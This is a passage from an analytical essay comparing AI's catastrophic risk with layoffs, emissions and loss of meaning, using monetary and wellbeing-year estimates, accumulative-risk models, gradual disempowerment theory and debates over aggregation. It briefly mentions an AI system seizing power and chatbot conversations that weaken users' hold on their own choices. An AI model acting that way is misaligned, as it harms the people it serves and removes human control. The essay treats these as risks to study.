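If the world's data centres emitted 350 million tonnes of CO2 a year for ten years, the level the IEA projects for 2035, the damage at $185 a tonne would be about $650 billion. Even if Americans bore all of it, which they would not, it would cost them $1,900 each. Adding the layoffs would bring the total to $6,100 each, equivalent to a 0.06% risk of death. This total overstates AI's share of the harm, because data centres also run many other services. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* estimates that AI systems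 alone may have emitted between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes in 2025.

Governments do not always use such prices. The Trump administration told federal agencies to leave climate damage out of their cost-benefit analyses unless the law requires it, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. Earlier official values ranged from $42 to $190 a tonne.

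Counting deaths is a way to check the result without putting a price on anyone's life. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates how many people one extra tonne would kill by 2100 through changes in temperature. Its central figure is 2.26 deaths per 10,000 tonnes, or one death for about every 4,400 tonnes, which is the lifetime emissions of 3.5 average Americans. At that rate, ten years of data-centre emissions at the projected level would kill about 790,000 people. A risk of about 0.01% that everyone on Earth dies has the same expected toll, and that is a hundredth of the 1% risk.

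Bressler bases his central figure on 4.1 °C of warming by 2100. If warming stops at 2.4 °C, the figure is less than half as large, because deaths rise steeply with each further degree. The harm from a data centre's emissions therefore depends partly on how much everyone else emits. His range is also very wide, and at its low end extra emissions prevent deaths.

Pricing deaths brings in further judgements that counting them avoids. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* estimates that the United States bore 43% of the world's monetary cost from Covid deaths, though it had fewer than a fifth of the deaths on the figures Jones gives. The shares differ because the method puts a higher price on lives in rich countries, where people can pay more for safety. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, recommend stating the number of deaths before converting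 it into money, so that readers can see such judgements. The number of deaths to be priced is also disputed. *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change*, which allows for people adapting to heat, puts the cost of deaths at $17.10 to $36.60 a tonne, well below Rennert and colleagues' $90.

### The comparison in wellbeing-years

A *wellbeing-year* is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If a woman's satisfaction falls from 7 to 6 and stays there for three years, she loses three wellbeing-years.

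Putting death on this scale requires a *neutral level*, the satisfaction at which living is neither better nor worse for a person than not living. The expected cost of a risk of death is then

risk × years of life left × (life satisfaction − neutral level)

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live and a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10, and the neutral level is 2. A 1% chance that everyone dies would then mean an expected loss of 0.01 × 40 × (7 − 2), or 2 wellbeing-years per person. If AI lowered everyone's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for ten years, the loss would be the same. Measured in money, by contrast, the 1% risk cost 24 times as much as 17 million layoffs.

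### Why the two answers differ

Part of the difference comes from the size of the harms rather than the scales. Measured in wellbeing-years, a fall of 0.2 points for every American is a much larger harm than 17 million layoffs.

By Clark and colleagues' figures, a person loses about 0.7 wellbeing-years from a year of unemployment, not counting the effect of lost income, and less than 0.2 from a year on half their income. An $84,000 loss, spread evenly over twenty years and discounted as Davis and von Wachter did, means about 11% less pay each year. If equal percentage cuts do equal harm, this pay cut takes away at most 0.7 wellbeing-years over the twenty years, so one year of unemployment is at least as bad as two decades of lower pay.

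If the 17 million workers are unemployed for two years, they lose up to 2.1 wellbeing-years each. Averaged over all Americans, that is about 0.1 wellbeing-years per person, equivalent to a mortality risk of about 0.05%. The calculation in money gave a similar figure, 0.04%.

The agreement is partly luck, because the money sum leaves out the misery of being unemployed but gives lost pay more weight than the life-satisfaction data do. If 40 years at five points above neutral are worth $10 million, one wellbeing-year is worth $50,000, and $84,000 is worth about 1.7 wellbeing-years. The life-satisfaction data suggest 0.7 at most. These possible errors cancel here, but they would not for someone who never worked again and received full compensation. Her loss would be zero in money but could reach 7 wellbeing-years within a decade.

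The gap is larger when people keep their pay but lose something else. Suppose software takes over the decisions that made millions of jobs feel worthwhile, while wages stay the same. An economist who counts only earnings will find no loss. But if average satisfaction falls by 0.2 points for ten years, the loss is worth $100,000 per person at the same rate of $50,000 per wellbeing-year. Wages and prices don't reflect most of what work and purpose are worth to people. Economists could try to include this value by measuring how much pay people would give up for work they find useful.

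None of this makes a fall of 0.2 points likely. About half of Americans have jobs, so if the whole loss fell on workers, each would have to lose 0.4 points, more than half the loss from unemployment. Brief experiments in which people felt bored after using ChatGPT are far from enough to show a loss that large. Life satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of meaning, since someone perfectly content with a pointless job loses nothing on this scale.

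### What changes the result

The table shows how the per-person cost of the risk changes with the assumptions. Each row after the first changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Cost in money | Cost in wellbeing-years | Ten-year fall in everyone's satisfaction that costs as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, neutral level of 2, only people alive now | $100,000 | 2 | 0.2 points |
| Risk of 0.1% | $10,000 | 0.2 | 0.02 points |
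| Risk of 5% | $500,000 | 10 | 1 point |
| Neutral level of 0 | $100,000 | 2.8 | 0.28 points |
| Neutral level of 5 | $100,000 | 0.8 | 0.08 points |
| One future generation counts too | $300,000 | 6 | 0.6 points |

The estimated probability of catastrophe matters most, because experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands. If it is 0.1%, the monetary cost of the risk is still more than twice that of the layoffs. If it is 0.01%, the risk costs $1,000 per person, less than a quarter of the layoffs' cost.

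The neutral level affects only the wellbeing-years, and any choice of level has unpleasant consequences. If it is 5, a person whose satisfaction is 4 counts as better off dead, which many people at 4 would deny. If it is 2, saving someone at 4 does two fifths as much good as saving someone at 7 with the same number of years left. People in poor countries tend to report lower satisfaction, so this scale, like the one in money, can give their lives less weight.

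The last row follows Jones, who adds one future generation as large as the present population. He values a newborn's life at twice that of an average American, who is about 40, so the total triples. In his main case, this raises the best level of spending on AI risk from 15.8% of output to 29.5%. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the expected loss from a 1% risk would be millions of wellbeing-years for each person alive today. No temporary fall in satisfaction could be as large, since a person with 40 years left and a satisfaction of 7 has only 280 wellbeing-years to lose.

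A fall in satisfaction could matter as much as a risk of extinction if it lasted for every later generation, because both losses would then grow with the number of future people. A 1% chance of losing lives that are five points above neutral has the same expected loss as a certain, permanent drop of 0.05 points, however many people are still to come. Someone who believes that AI will permanently take meaning out of human life can therefore use the longtermist's arithmetic. She would have to explain why people would never recover, which is at least as hard to establish as a 1% chance of extinction.

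### Values that may not fit on one scale

Some philosophers doubt that any single scale can measure such different harms. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. His test is to improve one option slightly and see whether it becomes better than the other. Suppose a minister can't say whether it is better to protect a million people's sense of purpose or to lower the risk of a catastrophe by a certain amount. If the two were equally good, protecting a million and one people would be better than lowering the risk. But the minister will probably still be unsure, which suggests that the options weren't equal.

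Raz also thinks that refusing certain trades is part of valuing some things properly. Many people would take a job that keeps them away from their spouse for a month, but would be insulted by an offer of money simply to stay away. On this view, an economist who puts a dollar value on an hour of friendship has misunderstood what friendship is.

Ruth Chang argues that values can be compared even if they lack a common unit. We have no unit for measuring how much more or less creative Mozart was than Michelangelo, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. If that sculptor improved by small steps until he was as creative as Michelangelo, it would be odd for one small step to make the comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

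Her argument helps in extreme cases. One programmer's slightly duller job matters less than a million deaths, even though boredom and death are very different harms. But it leaves a wide range of less extreme cases in which a minister could reasonably prioritize either harm, and a calculation to two decimal places would hide that choice.

The usual reply is that budgets force a comparison anyway. A government with $1 billion to spend on the two problems must divide it somehow, and any division reflects a judgement about what each is worth. This is true, but having to make that judgement doesn't show that the harms can be measured on one scale. Similarly, a woman who has to choose between becoming a doctor and a violinist will choose one, but her choice doesn't show that it was the better career.

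Budgets can also imply values for a life that are hard to defend. Chevalier estimates that the American government spent about $0.75 million per expected life saved from asteroids. Its transport department values a life at $14.2 million. Both programmes save lives, so the gap can't be justified by saying that their benefits are incommensurable. If both figures are right, moving money from the most expensive road safety projects to asteroid defence would save more people.

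### From the size of a harm to its priority

Even if everyone accepted that, measured in money, the catastrophic risk is 24 times as large as the earnings losses, the best use of the next billion dollars would also depend on how much of each harm it would prevent. If $1 billion spent on helping workers prevents 1/1,000 of the earnings losses, $1 billion spent on safety does more good only if it removes more than about 1/24,000 of the risk. A ten-year fall of 0.2 points in everyone's satisfaction is as large a harm as the risk, so compared with spending to prevent that fall, safety spending does more good only if it removes a larger share of its harm.

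## When gradual harms could add up to catastrophe

Mass layoffs and the risk of extinction may be connected, although the comparisons in money and wellbeing-years treated them as separate harms. Laying off 17 million people would cost $4,200 per American in lost pay. If the layoffs also made the country so unstable that everyone's risk of death rose by a tenth of a percentage point, the extra risk would cost another $10,000 per person. Some philosophers and AI researchers go further and think structural effects could themselves grow into an existential catastrophe, in which case the two groups of concerns partly overlap.

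### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could ruin humanity's prospects. A *decisive* risk comes from one sudden, enormous event, such as an AI system seizing power. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller harms that weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) counts Ord's *The Precipice* among the works that expect AI systems to seize control quickly. But a slow loss would also be existential if it were permanent.

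The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis, in which no single bank sets out to bring down the system. Deregulation lets banks hold smaller reserves, and for years nothing goes wrong, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's reserves can cover losses on 10% of its loans. It would survive a recession in which 7% go bad. It would also survive if its reserves covered only 9% or 8%, so cutting them looks harmless. If they covered only 6%, it would fail, and the banks that lent to it might fail too.

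Kasirzadeh applies this pattern to whole societies. An invented example shows the stages:

1. *Disturbance:* AI replaces a large number of office workers.
2. *Spread:* they stop paying their mortgages, banks lose money and tax revenue falls.
3. *Weakened resilience:* the government cuts its disease monitoring, while faked videos leave many people unwilling to believe official advice.
4. *Trigger:* a dangerous new virus appears.
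5. *Collapse:* the virus spreads much further than it would have before, and food supplies, electricity and government fail one after another.

In her "perfect storm" scenario, several harms converge in this way: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. Only the economic instability is clearly a structural effect. An AI-designed pathogen would be a capability risk, and neither environmental damage nor loss of meaning is on the list. The scenario is therefore stronger evidence that the two groups of concern can combine to cause a catastrophe than that structural effects could cause one alone.

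The last stage, extinction or permanent collapse, is the hardest to establish. Europe lost roughly a third or more of its people to the Black Death and recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence, and that anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to explain why people in very different places would all fail to adapt. Anyone arguing that a collapse would be permanent likewise has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

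### How people could lose power without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a permanent loss that needs no collapse at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States and firms serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because states and firms depend on their labour, taxes and cooperation.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, competition pushes firms and governments to use it, and those that refuse fall behind.
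3. They then depend on people much less, so they have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others, for example when companies that have replaced their workers use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.
5. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and have no way to regain control.

A government has less incentive to protect workers when it relies less on taxing them. Suppose $80 of every $100 in revenue comes from workers. A policy that ruins a tenth of them costs the government about $8. If AI companies pay nearly all the tax and workers pay only $5, the same policy costs it 50 cents. A ruler also has to worry that soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd will refuse, because their own relatives may be in it. Armed drones would remove that worry. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, and even if each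 one did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing out the money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in how they are governed. Their position is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay prosperous while losing influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

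Norway is a counterexample, since it has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy. Like many countries now adopting AI, it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. But Norway still depends on its people, most of whom work and pay tax, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

The argument also complicates the proposal to tax those who gain from AI and compensate those who lose. A family that lives on a state payment no longer has the leverage its members had as workers and taxpayers, and its dependence gives the state leverage over it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the payments solve the economic problem only while the government remains well disposed.

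*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The way democracies treat pensioners supports this answer. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what they meant. Voting can evidently protect people whose labour a state doesn't need, but we don't know whether it could do so if the state needed almost nobody's labour, because no such state has existed.

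### Present-day AI as a risk factor

Both accounts assume either a long accumulation of harms or AI that can replace most workers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's (2022) argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* needs neither assumption. Following Ord, they define an *existential risk factor* as something that may not be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

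Existing AI could contribute to catastrophe in several ways. Competition over AI could worsen relations between nuclear powers. Social media algorithms that promote whatever holds people's attention can spread false claims about vaccines, which would make the next pandemic harder to contain. Facial recognition could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.

The importance of a risk factor depends on how likely AI is to bring it about and how much difference it makes:

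added risk = P(*F*) × [P(*C* given *F*) − P(*C* without *F*)]

Here *F* is the factor and *C* is the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI destroys public trust in health advice, and that this would raise the chance of an existential pandemic from 1% to 2%. AI would then add 0.2 percentage points of risk. To add a full percentage point, the risk Jones assumes for AI, the loss of trust would have to raise the chance from 1% to 6%. So a real risk factor can still matter much less than a direct risk.

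Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out AI's benefits, which might include faster vaccine design, so they don't show that AI raises these risks on balance. Most of their factors are arms races, surveillance and disinformation, which are structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad sense but are not effects on jobs, the environment or meaning.

### The argument for equal priority

Taken together, these ideas suggest an argument for giving both groups of concern the same priority:

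1. If capability risks deserve high priority because they could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, so does anything else that could do the same, is about as likely to, and is about as easy to prevent.
2. Structural effects could permanently ruin humanity's prospects.
3. They are about as likely to do so as capability risks, and about as easy to prevent.
4. So structural effects deserve the same priority as capability risks.

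The first premise is hard to object to, since it makes no difference to people whether they lose their future in a day or over fifty years. The second premise is plausible for some structural effects.

The third has very little support. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the risk is substantial but give no number. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control of the Earth to human-level AI and then die out from causes such as pollution, resource depletion or war. This estimate is one person's judgement, and it concerns an economy that AI can run without people, so it depends on much the same forecast about powerful AI as the fear of losing control of AI.

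Prevention may also be harder. A government that tries to keep terrorists from getting an AI-designed pathogen has nearly everyone on its side, but gradual disempowerment begins with AI doing useful work well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that the risk is therefore difficult to manage at its source, and that most of the effort would have to go into managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are still met. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

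The argument does reveal a gap in work on capability risks. Even if alignment research succeeded completely and every AI system did what its owner wanted, the owners could still use them to replace everyone else. Aligned systems might also help ordinary people see what was happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI "delegates" to represent people's interests, but the delegates' advice would be of little use to people who had no power to act on it.

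### Whether each effect could lead to a permanent loss

The path to catastrophe through *economic dependence* is the most developed, because the theory explains both why people would lose power and why they couldn't get it back. The supporting evidence is historical. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens as they came to rely on them for taxes and soldiers, and oil states suggest that governments can become less responsive when they rely on their citizens less. Nobody has observed AI causing this, and labour still receives around 60% of American income.

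If gradual harms could add up to catastrophe, some economic problems also deserve priority over others. The important questions are who owns the AI, who commands the police and the army, and whether citizens can still remove a government. Retraining a translator as a teacher helps her, but does little to prevent disempowerment if AI later takes over teaching too.

*Environmental harm* has no comparable path to catastrophe. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) warn of "potentially irreversible" damage as AI spreads through industries such as farming and oil. They acknowledge that the size of these risks is uncertain, and they use six interviews to illustrate the mechanisms, not to show how common those mechanisms are. Damage can also be irreversible without being existential. The extinction of a frog species is permanent, but it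 may barely change humanity's prospects. Twenty years of data-centre emissions would warm the world by about 0.003 °C, far too little to end civilisation.

A more serious environmental danger would come from an AI-run economy that kept taking land, water and energy after people had lost the power to stop it. The damage could be enormous, but it would result from people's disempowerment, so it is a different kind of problem from the electricity use of today's data centres.

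*Loss of meaning* also needs a separate argument, and the closest one is about culture. Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideologies that ruin their believers have usually died out with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas without human believers, that limit would disappear. But this argument is about who shapes culture, and people could lose control of their culture and still feel that their lives were full of purpose.

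Perhaps people without a sense of purpose would stop defending their own interests. The apathy in Marienthal makes this believable, although the villagers' poverty may explain much of it. There is some evidence about people leaving their judgement to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that about 8% of chatbot conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential to disempower the user, which roughly means weakening his hold on his own beliefs and choices. Actual disempowerment was rarer. The risk was minimal in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

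*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people might permanently lose their skills. It cites a study in which doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to look for bowel growths found 21% fewer of them once they had to work without it. The model assumes that people forget what they don't practise, and that they need some existing ability in order to learn. It predicts that when AI becomes capable enough, people's own ability collapses suddenly and doesn't return, although occasional AI failures keep people capable by making them practise. The predicted loss is permanent largely because of the assumption about learning. But a doctor who can no longer spot growths well can learn again from textbooks, recordings or a colleague, so the skill would disappear only if the whole profession lost all of these.

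Vredenburgh suggests that wellbeing could matter more directly. If competition with AI made people's lives bad enough on average, she would call that an existential threat even if nobody died and everyone remained free. A permanent and nearly total loss of meaning might qualify, but there is no evidence that one is coming.

### What precaution requires when harm builds slowly

The *precautionary principle* is one response to weak evidence about a terrible outcome. Roughly, it holds that decision-makers should not choose a policy with a significant chance of causing very serious harm, even if its expected benefits are large. Vredenburgh argues that it is unclear what the principle requires when harm accumulates.

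Her paper replies to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who ask how humanity might survive powerful AI. One way is to ban it, and the three think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh objects that accumulative risk may not produce such an accident in time. A weakened system can absorb shocks much as a healthy one does until it reaches a tipping point, so nothing happens before then that would frighten politicians into acting. She adds that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be treating the victims merely as a means.

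Careful reflection has its own problem, which Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precautionary principle forbids any decision with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing catastrophe. Each new use of AI adds a chance of 1 in 100,000 and brings clear benefits, so each is allowed. After 1,000 such decisions, the total chance is about 1%, ten times the limit, although every decision followed the rule. If the government had considered all 1,000 decisions together, the same principle would have forbidden them. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess decisions separately or together, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given their record on climate change.

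Governments sometimes limit the combined effect of many small actions. A fisheries agency, for example, caps the year's total catch because no single boat depletes the stock. A similar cap on AI would be much harder to set, since nobody knows what to count or where the tipping point is. Vredenburgh's more practical suggestion is to copy the stress tests that central banks introduced after the financial crisis. A government could test whether hospitals, payment systems and power stations would keep working if their AI systems failed for a week. The results would be useful even if accumulative risk turned out to be small.

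### Whether people would push back

Jedlička's main objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues is that people in their scenarios hardly resist. The feedback loops in those scenarios only make things worse, but real societies also have feedback that slows a harmful change, because people notice it and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did so in the 1830s. Those revolts had little lasting effect, but American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may organise more effectively than the machine-breakers did, and that countries with different laws and traditions will not all move in the same direction.

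An Australian scheme illustrates both sides of this disagreement. It used an automated system to send debt notices to welfare recipients, who then had to prove they owed nothing. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that the system hid the harm from ministers long after complaints would have overwhelmed a human bureaucracy. Eventually, though, the government ended the scheme and refunded the money, and a Royal Commission investigated what had happened.

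Most social harms have been recoverable in this way, which is good evidence against any claim that AI's present effects are already leading to permanent loss. It is weaker evidence about an economy that no longer needs people. Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, since a civilisation that failed to recover would not be here to study its history. The writers who struck in 2023 had leverage because studios needed them. If resistance works only while people are still needed, it has to come early, when the harm is small and easy to dismiss.

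The theory of gradual disempowerment is hard to test. In the relative version, people lose influence even as the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve, so those improvements don't count against it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income, the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. If AI took over much of the economy and citizens could still vote out governments and change the laws that mattered to them, the theory would begin to look wrong. Researchers who predict disempowerment should say in advance what results would change their minds.

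There is also a moral objection to relying on this argument. If the trouble of a translator who can't pay her rent deserves high priority because unemployment might make the next pandemic worse, then evidence that unemployment has no effect on pandemics would remove that reason to help her, even though she would be just as poor. The link to catastrophe can add to the reasons for helping her without replacing them. But someone who uses only this link to defend equal priority is no longer claiming that her loss matters that much for its own sake.

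## Fairness, rights and who sets the priorities

The comparisons in money and wellbeing-years added up everyone's gains and losses, so enough small gains to other people could outweigh the loss to a translator who can't pay her rent. Some philosophers object to this adding up, which they call *aggregation*. They think priority should depend on how strong a claim each individual has to help, not on the total.

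### Comparing people one at a time

John Taurek took this idea furthest in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He argued that someone who can rescue either five strangers or one has no duty to rescue the five, and suggested that he would flip a coin. He reasoned that nobody suffers five deaths, just as nobody suffers a migraine when a thousand people have mild headaches. Parfit replied that we save the larger number because we give each person equal weight, so five people count for more than one.

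Thomas Scanlon reached a less surprising view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that people should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject, and that each objection to a principle must come from one person's point of view. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and waiting until the match ends would leave him in pain for another hour. Scanlon thinks we should free him now however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his. If we could add up the viewers' disappointment, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. When individual claims are equally strong, Scanlon thinks the larger number should decide, so he would save the five.

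*Limited aggregation* is a compromise that lets weaker claims add up against a stronger one only if they are strong enough to be *relevant* to it. Ten people's claims to avoid paralysis of all four limbs can outweigh one person's claim to avoid death, but no number of headaches can. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) draws on the work of the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve for a test of relevance, which is that a claim is relevant only if its holder could permissibly refuse to give it up to save the other person. You may refuse to become paralysed to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to put up with a headache. Similarly, a man who sees a child choking across the road should cross to help, even if there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him, so a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a large one.

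### A 1% risk of death against 100 million jobs

Suppose governments can remove a 1% risk that AI kills all eight billion people alive or save 100 million workers from certain job loss, but not both. On the earlier figures, an average person who dies loses 200 wellbeing-years, so a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of 2. Losing a job means a loss of up to 2.1 wellbeing-years.

In total, the risk is by far the larger harm, at 16 billion wellbeing-years against 210 million for the job losses. Between individuals, the claims are almost equal. Saving a worker's job is worth 2.1 wellbeing-years to her, and removing the risk is worth 2 to someone whose job is safe. But the worker would die in the catastrophe too, so removing the risk is also worth 2 to her, and her net claim to have her job saved instead is only 0.1. Governments should therefore remove the risk even if they refuse to add up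 harms across people.

They may not be able to remove all of the risk, though. The table shows how the claims change when the same effort reduces the risk by less (the job numbers are invented).

| Fall in everyone's risk of death | Jobs the effort could save instead | Claim of a person whose job is safe (wellbeing-years) | Net claim of a worker who would lose her job (wellbeing-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
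| 1 percentage point | 100 million | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 100 million | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 | 0.0000002 | 2.1 |

If each person's risk of dying falls by 0.1 percentage points, a strict one-to-one comparison favours the workers, but limited aggregation probably doesn't. Limited aggregation adds weaker claims together if each is serious enough to be relevant to the stronger claim. Hardly anyone would say you must accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying to save a stranger's job, so the claims of the billions of people who face that risk are relevant and can be added together.

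The last row applies to the donor with $100,000, whose gift would save eight lives in expectation, far more good in total than saving ten jobs. But nobody could decently let a stranger lose her job to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of their own death. Claims to be spared so small a risk are therefore not relevant, and the ten workers come first.

But a million such gifts would either lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points or save 10 million jobs, and lowering the risk would then take priority under limited aggregation. As with the precautionary principle, the answer depends on whether people judge their decisions separately or together.

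### Prospects beforehand and losses afterwards

These figures describe people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. We can also judge by the losses people end up with, which can give a different answer. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, gives an example with five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five to survive. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease, and one dose each would protect them all. Beforehand, Bernard faces almost certain death and each of the others only a one-in-five risk, so his claim is by far the strongest. Afterwards, one person will have died whichever option we choose, so the claims are equal. If there were only a 60% chance that one of the five would fall ill, that person's claim would have 60% of its full strength.

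Suppose each of the eight billion people faced a separate 1% risk of death, as they might from a pollutant. About 80 million people would almost certainly die, each with a claim worth 200 wellbeing-years, far more than a worker's 2.1. But the risk of an AI catastrophe is shared, with a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does. Curran's method counts each of the eight billion possible deaths at 1% of its full strength, so each claim is again worth only 2 wellbeing-years. Judging by losses therefore does little to strengthen the case for preventing a shared catastrophe.

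This view can even put an environmental harm ahead of a catastrophe with the same expected death toll. On Bressler's central estimate, ten years of data-centre emissions would kill roughly 790,000 people. Nobody can say who they would be, but if the estimate is right, their deaths are nearly certain, so their claims count almost in full. A 0.01% risk of extinction has about the same expected toll, but each claim against it counts at only a ten-thousandth of its full strength.

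In Curran's main case, a philanthropist can pay either for treatment that saves ten patients from certain death or for AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill a country's 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation (100,000,000 × 0.0000005). Curran argues that anyone sceptical of aggregation should still save the patients, whether they judge by prospects or by losses. If the 100 million risks were separate, the philanthropist could tell the patients that about 50 other people would live because of his choice. He can't say this when the risk is shared, because he is almost certain that the research will save nobody. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* similarly concludes that a strict ban on aggregation probably doesn't support strong longtermism.

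One way to avoid this result is to decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for probability. A possible death from AI could then be weighed against a patient's death, even if it was unlikely. Curran objects with the example of a new flight path that saves many passengers time but creates a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we ignored how unlikely the islander's death is when judging relevance, the passengers' convenience would count for nothing, and we would have to forbid the flight.

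Curran doesn't think her argument settles the matter. It would also rule out much of what governments do about natural disasters, and she believes a plausible moral theory should at least permit work on such risks. She suspects that no theory can permit this work and also stop many trivial losses from outweighing one person's death. Her conclusion applies most clearly to actions that change each person's risk by a minute amount, as most donations do. It applies less clearly to a national programme that removes a large part of a 1% risk.

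### People alive today have claims on both sides

Everyone in the examples above, including the country's 100 million people, is already alive and would die in a catastrophe. So the examples don't involve the conflict that critics of longtermism often describe between present people, who need help now, and future people, who may never exist.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. As a contractualist like Scanlon, she accepts only two, that existing people would suffer pain or death and that they would suffer psychological trauma. She rejects the other two, that millions of people would never be born and that civilisation would end. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, disagree and argue that contractualist theories leave room for a claim to come into existence. Floris (2026),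 in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people already have some rights as "expected persons".

A call-centre worker in Manila can object both to losing her job to AI and to a company in California exposing her to a risk of death, regardless of how much future people matter. The company's owners keep most of the profit from taking that risk, while she gets little of it. She therefore has a fairness complaint about the catastrophic risk as well as about her wages, and both complaints are stronger if harms to worse-off people count for more.

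### Duties that don't depend on a ranking

Someone who wrongfully harms others owes them repair, and someone about to do so ought not to go ahead. Neither duty depends on how the harm compares with the world's other problems. If a data centre drains a town's wells, its owner owes the town water, even if the money for it would save more lives if donated to a malaria charity.

The duty is less clear when AI takes work away from people. Electric lighting ruined candle makers, but its sellers did not wrong them by offering something better. A company that sells translation software may take a translator's clients without violating her rights. She has a better case if the company trained the software on her translations without asking or paying her, though people dispute whether that wrongs her. Otherwise, her claim is mainly against the state, which taxes the gains from cheaper translation and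 can share them with her.

A laboratory that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk of death without their consent. Drivers do this too, but the risk to each person is small, most people benefit from driving, and insurers compensate the victims. Nobody could compensate anyone after extinction, so the laboratory's whole duty must be to prevent it.

Rights also limit what people may do for the sake of distant benefits. A government may not take a village's water without compensation because a new data centre might help to cure a disease in fifty years, or imprison AI researchers without trial because one of them might build something dangerous. AlgorithmWatch starts from rights for reasons like these. But a right against every risk would require grounding all aircraft, because flying puts people like Curran's islander at risk. Most philosophers who believe in rights also allow exceptions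 to prevent a disaster. The hardest cases are those in which a policy would certainly violate a right to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

### A fair transition

Trade unions popularised the phrase "just transition" for the idea that coal miners and others in polluting industries should not bear the whole burden of the move to cleaner energy. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to AI. They want societies to build fairness into the move towards AI as it happens, especially for groups disadvantaged in the past. In practice, a firm might consult its translators before buying translation software, and the state might pay to retrain them before they lose their jobs.

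Jecker and colleagues also think talk of existential risk obscures the fact that AI might reduce other threats to humanity and that some existential risks have nothing to do with AI. They point out that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates about the ethics of their own products. In a blog post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), they say the power that a few companies are accumulating is a better starting point, and they recommend working with the people left behind.

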